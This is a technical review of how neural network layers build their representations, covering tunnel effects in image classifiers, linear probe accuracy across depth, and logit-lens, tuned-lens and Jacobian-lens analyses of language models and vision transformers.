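Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues argue in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) that large image classifiers divide into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the representation and add little accuracy. Masarczyk and colleagues place the start of the tunnel at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

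In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network without residual connections, the probe reached the 95% threshold on CIFAR-10 at layer 7. A 98% threshold gave the same layer, so the curve levels off abruptly. In a 34-layer residual network, the 95% threshold gave layer 20 and the 98% threshold gave layer 29. Any curve that levels off will cross 95% somewhere, and in the residual network the supposed boundary depends heavily on the threshold.

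Better evidence that the network has two parts comes from the number of directions in which the hidden states vary noticeably. In VGG-19, this number fell inside the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes. The states of each class also drew closer together, while the class centres moved apart. The tunnel therefore changes the representation in ways that barely affect probe accuracy once that accuracy is near its maximum. This needn't conflict with the law of data separation, which describes how tightly the classes cluster.

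Resetting the tunnel layers' weights to their initial values made the trained network much less accurate. Yet shorter VGG networks trained from scratch were about as accurate as the full one, provided they had at least as many layers as the original extractor. So the task doesn't seem to need the tunnel layers, even though a network trained with them depends on them.

Masarczyk and colleagues also varied the depth of fully connected networks. The tunnel always began at the fourth layer, and adding layers only made it longer. This is hard to reconcile with the gradual-refinement view, which suggests that a deeper network would spread the same progress over more layers. However, these networks had no residual connections, and the arguments for small steps apply mainly to networks with them.

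The tunnel reduced probe accuracy more when the classes changed. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on the layers of CIFAR-10 networks to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases the probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy fell after that, even though the tunnel layers kept the CIFAR-10 classes separate.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the tunnel effect is, using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They measured a tunnel's strength by comparing the accuracy of probes near the output with that of the probe at the best layer, both on unfamiliar datasets. In 39 networks, accuracy near the output was less than 80% of the best, which they class as a strong tunnel. Another 13 had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones and 4 had almost none.

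More varied training data weakened the tunnel effect. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. Dividing 10,000 training images among 100 classes instead of 10 also greatly reduced the tunnel. Among eight widely used models trained on ImageNet, Harun and colleagues found a tunnel only in the two versions of ResNet-50, and it was weak. The strong tunnels reported in 2023 may therefore be largely due to small images and few classes.

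The two groups also disagree about what the late layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes, then on the other five, and saved the network after each task. Replacing the first network's tunnel with the second's changed accuracy on the first task only from 92.0% to 92.5%. Harun and colleagues repeated the test with an 18-layer residual network and 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6% on small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% on larger ones, so the late layers of this network had learned something specific to the task.

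In one of their VGG-style networks, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the trained classes didn't reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14. Between those layers, the representation became better for the trained classes and worse for others, which is direct evidence of the conflict between labels. If the early layers had finished separating the trained classes, the probe for those classes would have levelled off by layer 9.

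### Peaks before the output

Language models often have their most useful representations well before the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the hidden states of several models on 32 tasks, which included classifying, grouping and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates these gains somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the larger ones.

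Skean and colleagues also probed five image transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy rose until the last layer in four of them, but it peaked in the middle layers of the fifth, AIM. AIM is trained to predict the patches of an image in order, much as a language model predicts words. The researchers conclude that this kind of training, called autoregressive, causes the peak.

Autoregressive training can't be the whole explanation, because Skean and colleagues also found that intermediate layers do better than the last one in BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. AIM differs from the other image models in both its prediction order and what its last layer has to produce. A representation suited to predicting the next patch or word may be less suited to sorting whole images or texts by topic.

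A much larger study suggests that the dataset also matters. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained about 90,000 probes on 15 image models and 18 datasets. The models included ViT and DINOv2, two of the models whose accuracy on ImageNet rose up to the last layer in the tests of Skean and colleagues. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple drawings, probes on intermediate layers of the same model families were more accurate than probes on the last layer. Accuracy in the same kind of network can therefore rise up to the last layer or peak earlier, depending on how far the images are from its training data.

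Across the datasets, the gain from choosing the best place to probe had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the difficulty of the dataset. Part of this correlation follows from how Odonnat and colleagues define difficulty, which is the error of a probe on the last layer. If that probe is already 99% accurate, no other probe can gain more than one percentage point. They avoided some of this problem in a separate test, where they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with blur, noise or altered contrast. As the damage became more severe, the best place to probe moved to earlier layers, although the classes stayed the same.

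Odonnat and colleagues also trained over 54,000 probes on nine language models, using 24 text classification tasks. The advantage of middle layers depended strongly on which vector within the layer they probed. The hidden state (the residual stream) at 60% of the depth beat the last layer's hidden state by only about 0.5 points on average, and did worse in the smallest Llama model. The normalised vector that enters the feed-forward block at the same depth beat the last layer's hidden state by 2.4 points. Part of the difference may arise because they averaged over tokens before probing, and normalisation prevents tokens with long vectors from dominating that average.

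In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that different layers of one network were best for different tasks. Their 50-layer image model learned to match pictures and videos with captions. They attached new components to each layer, including object detectors and a language model, so their results measure how useful a layer is, not strictly what a linear probe can decode. Layer 47 was best for answering questions about images, layers around 40 for detecting objects and estimating depth, and layer 32 for tracking objects between video frames. Performance fell less in the last layers on tasks closer to matching captions.

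Part of this pattern remained when they trained the image model together with a language model, reading from one of three layers:

| Layer | Writing captions | Questions about text and charts in images |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 112.8 | 65.5 |
| 47 | 115.7 | 65.9 |
| 50 (last) | 116.7 | 56.6 |

The two columns use different scales. Captioning, which is close to the original training, improved all the way to the last layer, but reading text in images got much worse over the last three layers.

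Bolya and colleagues identified a specific cause for the tracking peak. Up to layer 32, each image patch attended mainly to nearby patches. At layer 33, a few background patches abruptly became "global tokens" that all the others attended to. Their tracking method compares patches directly, so it needs local information and can't use these tokens. This peak does reflect a fairly sharp change in what the layers do, as the stage view would predict.

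### Labels the network learned to output

These results suggest that labels the network learned to output become easier to decode up to the last layer, while other labels are often easiest to decode at an earlier layer. The gradual and stage views could both be right about the same network, for different labels.

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained 18-layer residual networks on a tenth of ImageNet and probed them for two concepts. The first, "snakes", combined 17 of the trained classes. The second was a visual pattern with fine detail on one side that gives way to a smooth area on the other. Probes for snakes became more accurate with depth, while probes for the visual pattern did best in intermediate layers. Konz and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to output the snake classes but used the visual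 pattern only as an intermediate feature.

The comparison can't establish this by itself. Snakes are also a more abstract concept than a change in texture, so abstractness could explain the difference just as well. The choice of images may also have favoured the middle layers, because Konz and colleagues chose examples of the pattern that strongly activated neurons in an intermediate layer of another network. They also tested the probes for that pattern on only 20 images, so each image counted for five percentage points.

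Fine-tuning provides a more direct test, because it changes what a network has to output. Odonnat and colleagues probed a model before and after fine-tuning it on a new dataset. When the new data differed greatly from the original training data, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers before fine-tuning but rose steadily toward the final layers afterward. Similarly, after Bolya and colleagues trained their image model further with a language model, its last layer was best in every category of task. This included locating objects from a description, although the additional training data contained no examples of that task.

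The pattern therefore needs a broader definition than "labels seen in training", because three of the four image models whose ImageNet accuracy rose all the way to the last layer had not trained on ImageNet labels. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the last layer's task requires the same information as the label. This explanation is plausible but harder to test, because after seeing a curve, one can usually find a reason why the label was close to the task or far from it.

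Studies from 2026 of language models mostly support the broader version. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes for several labels on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Probes for whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly grew more accurate up to the deepest block, while probes for whether its answer was correct were most accurate near the middle. Refusing affects the words the model produces, whereas correct and wrong answers may begin in much the same way.

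*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used probes to predict whether a mathematical problem has a solution and whether the model says it does. In most of the models tested, the performance of both probes peaked in the middle or later layers (layer 16 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model), then levelled off or fell slightly. Even what the model says need not be easiest to decode at the last layer, because a language model outputs one token at a time and its verdict may come many tokens later.

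Other curves level off without a clear peak. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe predicted which prompts would derail a 70-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 (chance is 0.5) to 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a small model that never derailed in this way, so much of the early layers' accuracy could come from the prompts themselves. The additional accuracy on the plateau is harder to explain that way, though a larger model may also represent the same prompt in more detail.

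On a plateau like this, the "best layer" means little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used small nonlinear probes to detect false answers and found that they performed best between 40% and 90% of the depth. For one Llama model, the best block was between 14 and 17 on three ordinary datasets but 28 on an artificial one, where the choice was arbitrary because several late blocks had perfect scores.

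### Single images behind the average

Like average cosine similarity, average probe accuracy can hide what happens to individual inputs. Suppose 100 images pass through ten layers, and at each layer the probe classifies ten more of them correctly. Average accuracy rises in a straight line from 10% to 100%, although each image goes from misclassified to correctly classified in a single step.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, followed individual images through the network. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose hidden states were nearest to an image's own and took the majority class among them. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this class matches the network's final prediction at every remaining layer. Because the method isn't linear, it can detect clusters that a linear probe would miss,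 but it can also overlook linear differences between points that aren't clustered.

Confusing or mislabelled images had higher prediction depths than clear, typical ones. Average depth also increased with the apparent difficulty of the dataset, from pictures of clothing through house numbers to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ranking of images by depth was similar across random seeds and, to a lesser extent, across architectures. Predictions that settled in early layers were more often correct.

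For the easiest images, the votes gave the right class from the start, but the share of neighbours voting for it kept growing with depth. A probe that records only the winning class would miss this gradual change. For some other images, later layers made the prediction worse, even though average accuracy improved. Baldock and colleagues picked out 100 images on which the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network only 25%. They needed the true labels to find these images, so the method offers no general way to improve accuracy.

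The training labels also affect these paths. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a 16-layer VGG network until it had learned them. In the middle layers, the votes for mislabelled images tended to favour the original class, but in later layers they switched to the random label.

This comes close to testing the pattern, but each vote yields only one class. When the vote switches to the random label, accuracy on the original label has to fall, even if the original class is still easy to decode. Training a new linear probe on the original labels at every layer could show whether the original class becomes harder to decode or only stops determining the vote.

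### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would use images that vary independently in two ways, such as the object shown and the scene behind it. Researchers would choose the objects and scenes so that a new network learns both equally well. They would train some residual networks to name the object and others to name the scene, at several depths, and then train linear probes for both labels on every layer. The competing explanations predict different results:

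| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Labels rise to the end because the network learned to output them | The two curves exchange shapes when the training task changes |
| Abstract labels become decodable later | Each label keeps its curve, whichever task the network learned |
| Each layer contributes a small refinement | The curve for the trained label stretches as the network gets deeper |
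| Early layers build the representation in a fixed number of steps | The curve levels off at about the same layer number in deeper networks |
| The shape comes from the probe | The curve changes with the probe's regularisation, or disappears when a control task is subtracted |

To test whether autoregressive training causes the middle peak, researchers could train more networks to predict image patches without labels, some in a fixed order and some with patches hidden at random. If it does, only the networks that predict patches in a fixed order should show the peak. Recording the probe's probability for each image at every layer would show whether individual predictions change gradually or in one jump, which can't be determined from average accuracy or prediction depth.

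## Whether middle layers already hold the final prediction

A linear probe tests for a label that the researcher has chosen. To find out when the network's own prediction appears, researchers mostly use the logit lens, or a version of it with trained parts, and compare the prediction it gives at each layer with the final output. In many language models, the final prediction can be read well before the last layer, but how early depends on the word, the model and the lens.

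### Forty-eight layers of GPT-2

*interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, applied it to the largest GPT-2, a 48-layer model. One test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense. In later layers, it was often the right kind of word, and then a better candidate. After "an aut", for example, the top token was "oreceptor" before it changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was "million" and later a comma, although the text continues with "billion".

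By the middle layers, the token that GPT-2 finally ranked first was usually near the top, if not yet first. The KL divergence from the final output also shrank smoothly over most of the network. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 has a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle, which later layers refine.

The change was smooth except at the start. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, so applying the lens to the input vector returns the input token. After a single layer, the reading already looked more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected the readings to shift gradually from resembling the input in early layers to resembling the output in late ones.

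Part of this jump arises because KL divergence is very large when a reading gives almost no probability to the tokens that the final output favours. A reading that is nearly certain of the input token does this, and in places the divergence at the input was far above 30. A flat distribution over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would score at most 15.6 bits (10.8 with natural logarithms). The first layer could therefore have cut the divergence there by about half just by making the reading less certain, without predicting anything.

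GPT-2 discards its input less abruptly than nostalgebraist's first plots suggested. In the addendum, nostalgebraist called the picture of one jump followed by a smooth path misleading because KL divergence is not a distance. The addendum also includes each layer's divergence from the input. This divergence jumps too, but much less, and many input tokens keep a rank in the hundreds or thousands instead of dropping into the tens of thousands.

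Some predictions appear only in the last layers. One test text contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma". At the position where it makes this prediction, the logit lens ranked "plasma" low until the very last layers. At the first "plasma", the token kept a strikingly high rank in later layers. The answer may have been stored there until attention copied it to the later position. If so, the middle layers held the answer, but at a different position from the one where GPT-2 made the prediction.

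### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. Keeping the network's last layer in place before the classifier helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues had similar trouble with BLOOM and a 125-million-parameter OPT model. In more than half the layers of these two models, the lens's top token was often the input token.

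The network may already have made progress on predicting the next word even when the logit lens returns the input token at a middle layer. In a model that uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, the hidden state starts out pointing toward the input token, and the lens may keep returning that token until updates from later layers outweigh it.

The lens is also biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over a large sample of text, did the same for the final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the lens typically understates the probabilities of the final output's tokens by a factor of about 16 to 32. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters,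 differ by only 0.0068 bits.

The bias matters to the idea that the prediction improves as information comes in. A well-calibrated forecast can change a lot in a single case, but it should not drift in a predictable direction. If the lens gives "the" too low a probability in every middle layer, we can learn little from its later rise about what the network has just computed.

### Training the lens

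Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct these errors. The logit lens treats all later updates as zero, which is a poor substitute if the later layers add roughly the same vector to every input, because the final classifier then expects that vector to be there. Their first change is to put a learned constant vector b(ℓ) in place of the zero. They also add a learned matrix A(ℓ), which translates the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer:

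softmax(W norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

W and the final normalisation stay as they are. Training adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to minimise the average of

KL(final output ‖ lens reading)

over ordinary text. The target is the network's own output, so the true next word plays no direct part. The map starts as the identity, which makes the tuned lens a plain logit lens before its first training step, and 250 steps are enough.

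For the largest GPT-2, the matrix A(ℓ) has about 2.6 million entries, while a new classifier for one layer would need 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that such classifiers took much longer to train and often predicted worse.

On a sample passage, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. The tuned lens also had much less bias and predicted the next word better in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B. In these models, its predictions improved with depth and converged smoothly on the final output. So for models like GPT-Neo, much of what looked like a late, sudden prediction was due to the logit lens.

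Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers, which record how the coordinates vary together, to see how much the coordinates change with depth. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates that become very large at layer 4 dominate the comparison. When these are removed, the similarity between two layers falls smoothly as the distance between them grows. The last layer often differs sharply from the ones before it, which is a particular problem for the logit lens because its classifier fits only the last layer.

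They also applied each layer's trained map to the other layers and measured how much the prediction error rose. This transfer penalty was small for neighbouring layers. Its rank correlation with covariance similarity was −0.78, so maps transferred better between layers with more similar covariance. Transferring a map from a layer with the two outlying coordinates to a layer without them gave a larger penalty than the reverse. Apart from those coordinates, the way the network represents its prediction appears to change gradually across layers.

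Belrose and colleagues also repeated the gradient test of Jastrzębski and colleagues on Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly downhill in the loss. The cosine between the update and the downhill direction never exceeded 0.05 in size, so the two were within about three degrees of a right angle. But for random vectors of the same length, the cosine rarely exceeds 0.0006. Most updates therefore improve the prediction slightly, though this accounts for only a small part of each update.

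### Reading an answer or computing it

A trained map raises a new worry, because it might compute an answer that the layer itself has not reached. The network with two numbers per layer, from the start of this report, is a simple case. After its first layer, inputs of class A have the state (0, 1), and the logit lens gives A a probability of 0.50. A tuned lens can learn the matrix

A(1) = [0 3; 0 0]

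which sends (0, 1) to (3, 0), the final state. Its reading for A is then 0.998. But the remaining two layers exist to make exactly this move, and the lens has made it for them.

Belrose and colleagues reply that the lens is trained to match the network's own output, so training doesn't reward it for learning information the network lacks. Their argument rules out a lens that predicts better than the network, but a lens could still make predictions that the layer itself doesn't yet contain, because the final output includes what later layers compute.

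A stronger reply is that the map is too simple to replace most of a network. Apart from the final normalisation, the tuned lens is linear. It can reproduce the effect of later layers where they only move information into the coordinates of the output, but not where they do something nonlinear. In the earlier example, where the label depends on whether two numbers are equal, no linear reading can give the answer until a nonlinear layer has combined them. A correct tuned-lens reading therefore shows that a linear step is enough to reach the answer from that layer, and a correct logit-lens reading shows that even this step is unnecessary.

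Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the network. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions that most change the lens's output when the state's component in that direction is replaced with its average. They then made the same replacements in the running model, one direction at a time. The effects on the lens's output and the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

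A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most important directions at one token with values from another text, then compared the resulting change in the lens's distribution with the change in the model's final distribution. The two changes agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These results address the usual objection to probes, that they may pick up information the network doesn't use, but they don't show that the prediction already exists at that layer. In the two-number network, removing the second coordinate after the first layer would ruin both the tuned lens's reading and the final output. The lens would therefore pass the test perfectly, even though all the turning happens in later layers.

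*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps because its training pulls every layer's reading toward the final output. The review cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which the tuned lens skipped more of these steps than the logit lens did. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason when they looked for English words in the intermediate layers of a model producing a Chinese answer. The tuned lens is better for finding how early the final answer can be recovered, but the logit lens is less likely to hide intermediate steps.

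### Frequent words first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, gave four language models the beginnings of Wikipedia paragraphs and used the tuned lens to read the top token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the vocabulary made up more than 75% of top tokens at the first layer, but only about 33% at the output. About 80% of these frequent first-layer predictions had changed by the final layer, as had almost all first-layer predictions of rare tokens.

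In the guess-then-refine pattern, early layers predict words that are common everywhere, which is the best guess with little information about the context. Later layers replace these predictions as context accumulates.

The logit lens doesn't show this pattern. Its top tokens in early layers are mostly rare ones, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its known failure there. But the tuned lens would favour frequent tokens even if the early layers held no prediction. If its map could extract nothing from a layer, training would still adjust the constant b(ℓ) to bring the reading as close as possible to the average output, whose top token is a very common word.

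Gupta and colleagues reply that the tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final output does, but training pushes it to do so whether or not the layer contains a guess. They also argue that a bias from the training loss would appear at every layer, not just the early ones. However, the lens would be expected to fall back on frequent tokens only where the layer gives it little other information. Their best evidence comes from retraining the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1000. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, which is hard to explain by the loss alone, though they ran this check for only one word.

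The same doubt applies to their finding that easy words are predicted in earlier layers. They recorded the earliest layer at which the model's eventual output ranked first. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But a lens that always returned "the" would be correct at layer 1 whenever the eventual output was "the". Some of the difference may therefore come from the initial guess rather than from faster processing.

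This objection applies less to their results on facts. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict because the model has already written part of the name. A prediction therefore appears in earlier layers when the preceding text does more to narrow down what comes next.

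Gupta and colleagues found evidence of a change in the middle layers without using a lens. They took the hidden state from the answer position of a sentiment question, where the options are "positive" and "negative", and pasted it into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones. So in the early layers, the state at the answer position doesn't yet determine even the kind of answer, and the later layers can still get the right options from the rest of the text.

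In three of the four models, this change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B it didn't, partly because the lens kept listing "neutral", which was not an option. The agreement in the other three models is a useful check on how the tuned lens identifies the set of options, but not on which option it ranks first. On the multiple-choice questions, the top option kept changing in the second half of the network.

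Readings also tend to settle at later layers for harder inputs. Belrose and colleagues measured the saturation layer in Pythia 12B and compared it with each example's difficulty, measured by how late in training the model's answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was weaker on eight of them and negative on two. On one task, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The logit lens alone would therefore make harder examples of this kind appear to settle earlier.

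### When the middle is more accurate than the end

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a case where stopping at an earlier layer improves a model's answer, which should not happen if later layers only refine a prediction. They gave language models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with systematically wrong labels, such as reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped. The models tended to copy the error. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read the answer at each layer, comparing only the probabilities of the possible labels and correcting for a general preference for one label.

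Up to a certain layer, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were correct or incorrect. After that layer, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table gives the average accuracy over 14 datasets, with and without the later layers.

| Model | Wrong examples: full model | Wrong examples: later layers removed | Right examples: full model | Right examples: later layers removed |
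|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the gain is clear for GPT-J, doubtful for GPT2-XL and absent for GPT-NeoX. But these averages use one cut-off layer per model, and Halawi and colleagues saw accuracy fall in late layers in all 11 models they tested. Belrose and colleagues found the same fall with the tuned lens in BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens is unusable. In all three, accuracy on one dataset peaked at 40–45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the output.

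Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention. Removing only the late attention heads from GPT-J raised accuracy after wrong examples almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late feed-forward blocks hardly helped. They then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current input. Removing the five heads that did this most strongly, about 1% of all heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between accuracy after right examples and accuracy after wrong ones. They chose these heads on a separate toy task, so the result does not come merely from selecting heads that happened to work. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later identified two further groups of heads that help process false examples.

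In one sentiment task, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The middle layers then no longer beat chance when the examples in the prompt were wrong, so their earlier success must have come from the ordinary meaning of the label words. The middle layers held the answer the model would lean toward without the examples, and the late layers added what the examples taught, so it is too simple to describe the late layers as discarding a truth found in the middle.

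*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reports a late reversal that occurs without misleading examples. Language models had to say how often a letter occurs in a word, and did little better than the 33% expected by chance. Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. In the logit lens, the gap between the model's wrong answer and the right one widened mostly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of a wrong answer, usually "1", by about 30%.

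The paper interprets this as suppression of a correct answer. But its lens curves include only cases that ended in a wrong answer, so the wrong answer had to become more probable than the right one at some layer. The gap between them is also likely to start near zero in any model whose early readings spread probability over many tokens. The probes were less accurate at the position where the model answers than at the word itself, so some of the information about the count may never have reached the answer position. Better evidence of suppression would be a right answer that is more probable than the wrong one in earlier layers and less probable in later ones.

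### Classes inside a vision transformer

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the final classifier to every layer of seven vision transformers. They did this for both the class token and the image patch tokens, which are not direct inputs to the classifier in six of the seven networks. For each token, they ranked all the classes and scored the position of the correct one, from 0 for last to 1 for first.

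The average score rose with depth for both kinds of token in all seven networks. This measure is less strict than requiring the correct class to rank first, because with 1000 classes a score of 0.9 means that about 100 classes still rank above the correct one. In the last layer, the correct class ranked first in 52% to 90% of patches, depending on the network.

Patches that showed the object reached high scores in earlier layers than background patches, but both scored well by the late layers. To test whether a patch could reach a high score without the others, Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches in one network. The share of patches that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance. Blocking attention from the patches to the class token had no effect. The class information therefore builds up in patches across the whole image at once and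 does not come from the class token.

Vilas and colleagues also compared the lens with linear probes. The probes identified the class more accurately in some inner layers, but their scores didn't predict which patches mattered to the network's decision. The lens did better at this. However, the comparison was uneven because they used gradients with the lens to estimate how much attention to each patch would help the class token, but used only each patch's own score with the probes.

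The layer at which a class becomes readable can also differ between objects. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the logit lens to the image patches in a model that answers questions about pictures. For patches from a plate, the lens produced nothing useful until the middle layers, where it began to produce "plate", "white" and "round". For patches from a hat and a bowl, it produced the right noun in the earliest layers. Three objects are only an illustration, but they give a reason not to name a single layer at which a network recognises things.

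### What a list of tokens leaves out

A lens shows a hidden state only as token scores. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) adds that near-synonyms and translations have separate rows in the unembedding matrix, so a list of tokens can miss what they share. A state that represents the general concept "insect" might appear as a weak preference for several words. For the same reason, English tokens in the middle layers don't prove that the computation there is in English.

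Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information a lens reading loses. They showed models a picture of simple objects and asked whether a certain object was in it, with a one-word answer. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden state, from the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the final scores. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

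| What the probe reads | Accuracy for the object's colour | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for two tokens, all layers | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Final scores for the same two tokens | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| The same number of final scores as in the second row | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 2.00 |

The path of the "yes" and "no" scores through the layers contains far more information about the picture than their final values do. It still loses much of what the hidden state holds, especially about objects that the question didn't mention. In the fourth row, a control, the probe gets as many numbers as the whole trajectory contains, but all of them come from the output. For colour, the probe does better with these final scores than with the trajectory. Information that seems to vanish from the "yes" and "no"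 scores may have moved to the scores of other tokens, where someone looking only at the top answer would miss it.

The lenses can also detect a word that the model will produce much later. *MicroLens* (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B a question about the capital of the country where a landmark stands, and asked it to reason step by step. At the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning, the logit lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34, and the J-lens, which uses the network's own derivatives, did so from layer 25. The late layers therefore held the answer to the question, not an early version of the next token, since the model wrote its reasoning first.

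Conversely, a model can produce an answer that doesn't show up in any lens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* took the average difference between hidden states on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and prompts without them. Adding this vector to a hidden state often makes the model perform the task. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked in more than 10% of cases, even though the right answer was among the lens's top ten tokens in at most 10% of cases at any layer. The vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32.

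The lens readings came from runs without the added vector, so in some of these cases the model may have been going to answer incorrectly. With the vector added, the readings improved markedly in the Mistral models but hardly changed in Llama and Gemma, even though the models now gave the right answers. The vectors also produced incoherent lists of tokens. This suggests that the vectors encode something like an instruction that later layers carry out, rather than the answer itself.

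A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of the 14 gaps the paper tested it on. This lens could rescale and shift each coordinate but could not mix coordinates, so it would fail on any answer the network holds in rotated coordinates.

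## Whether all layers use the same coordinates

Neither cosine similarity to the final layer nor the logit lens can show whether an unreadable early layer lacks some content or stores it along other directions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes an early layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. If that assumption is wrong, a rising cosine curve may partly reflect a change in the directions that store the same content.

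Residual connections are one reason to expect layers to share coordinates. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) also argues that the network must express its answer in the directions of the unembedding matrix at the last layer, and that the easiest way to do this is to organise concepts along those directions in every layer. The evidence against shared coordinates includes the gradual drift in covariance that Belrose and colleagues measured, and the fact that the logit lens hardly works in some models.

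### A lens made from derivatives

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, try to measure how the coordinates at layer ℓ relate to those at the final layer instead of assuming the relation. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on how a tiny change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t shifts the final representation at that token and, through attention, at later tokens. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the shift, so for each of these tokens one matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect.

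This matrix differs from prompt to prompt, because the network isn't linear. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, therefore average it over every token t, over every token t′ from t onward, and over 1000 passages of 128 tokens:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

They then apply the network's own last step:

softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

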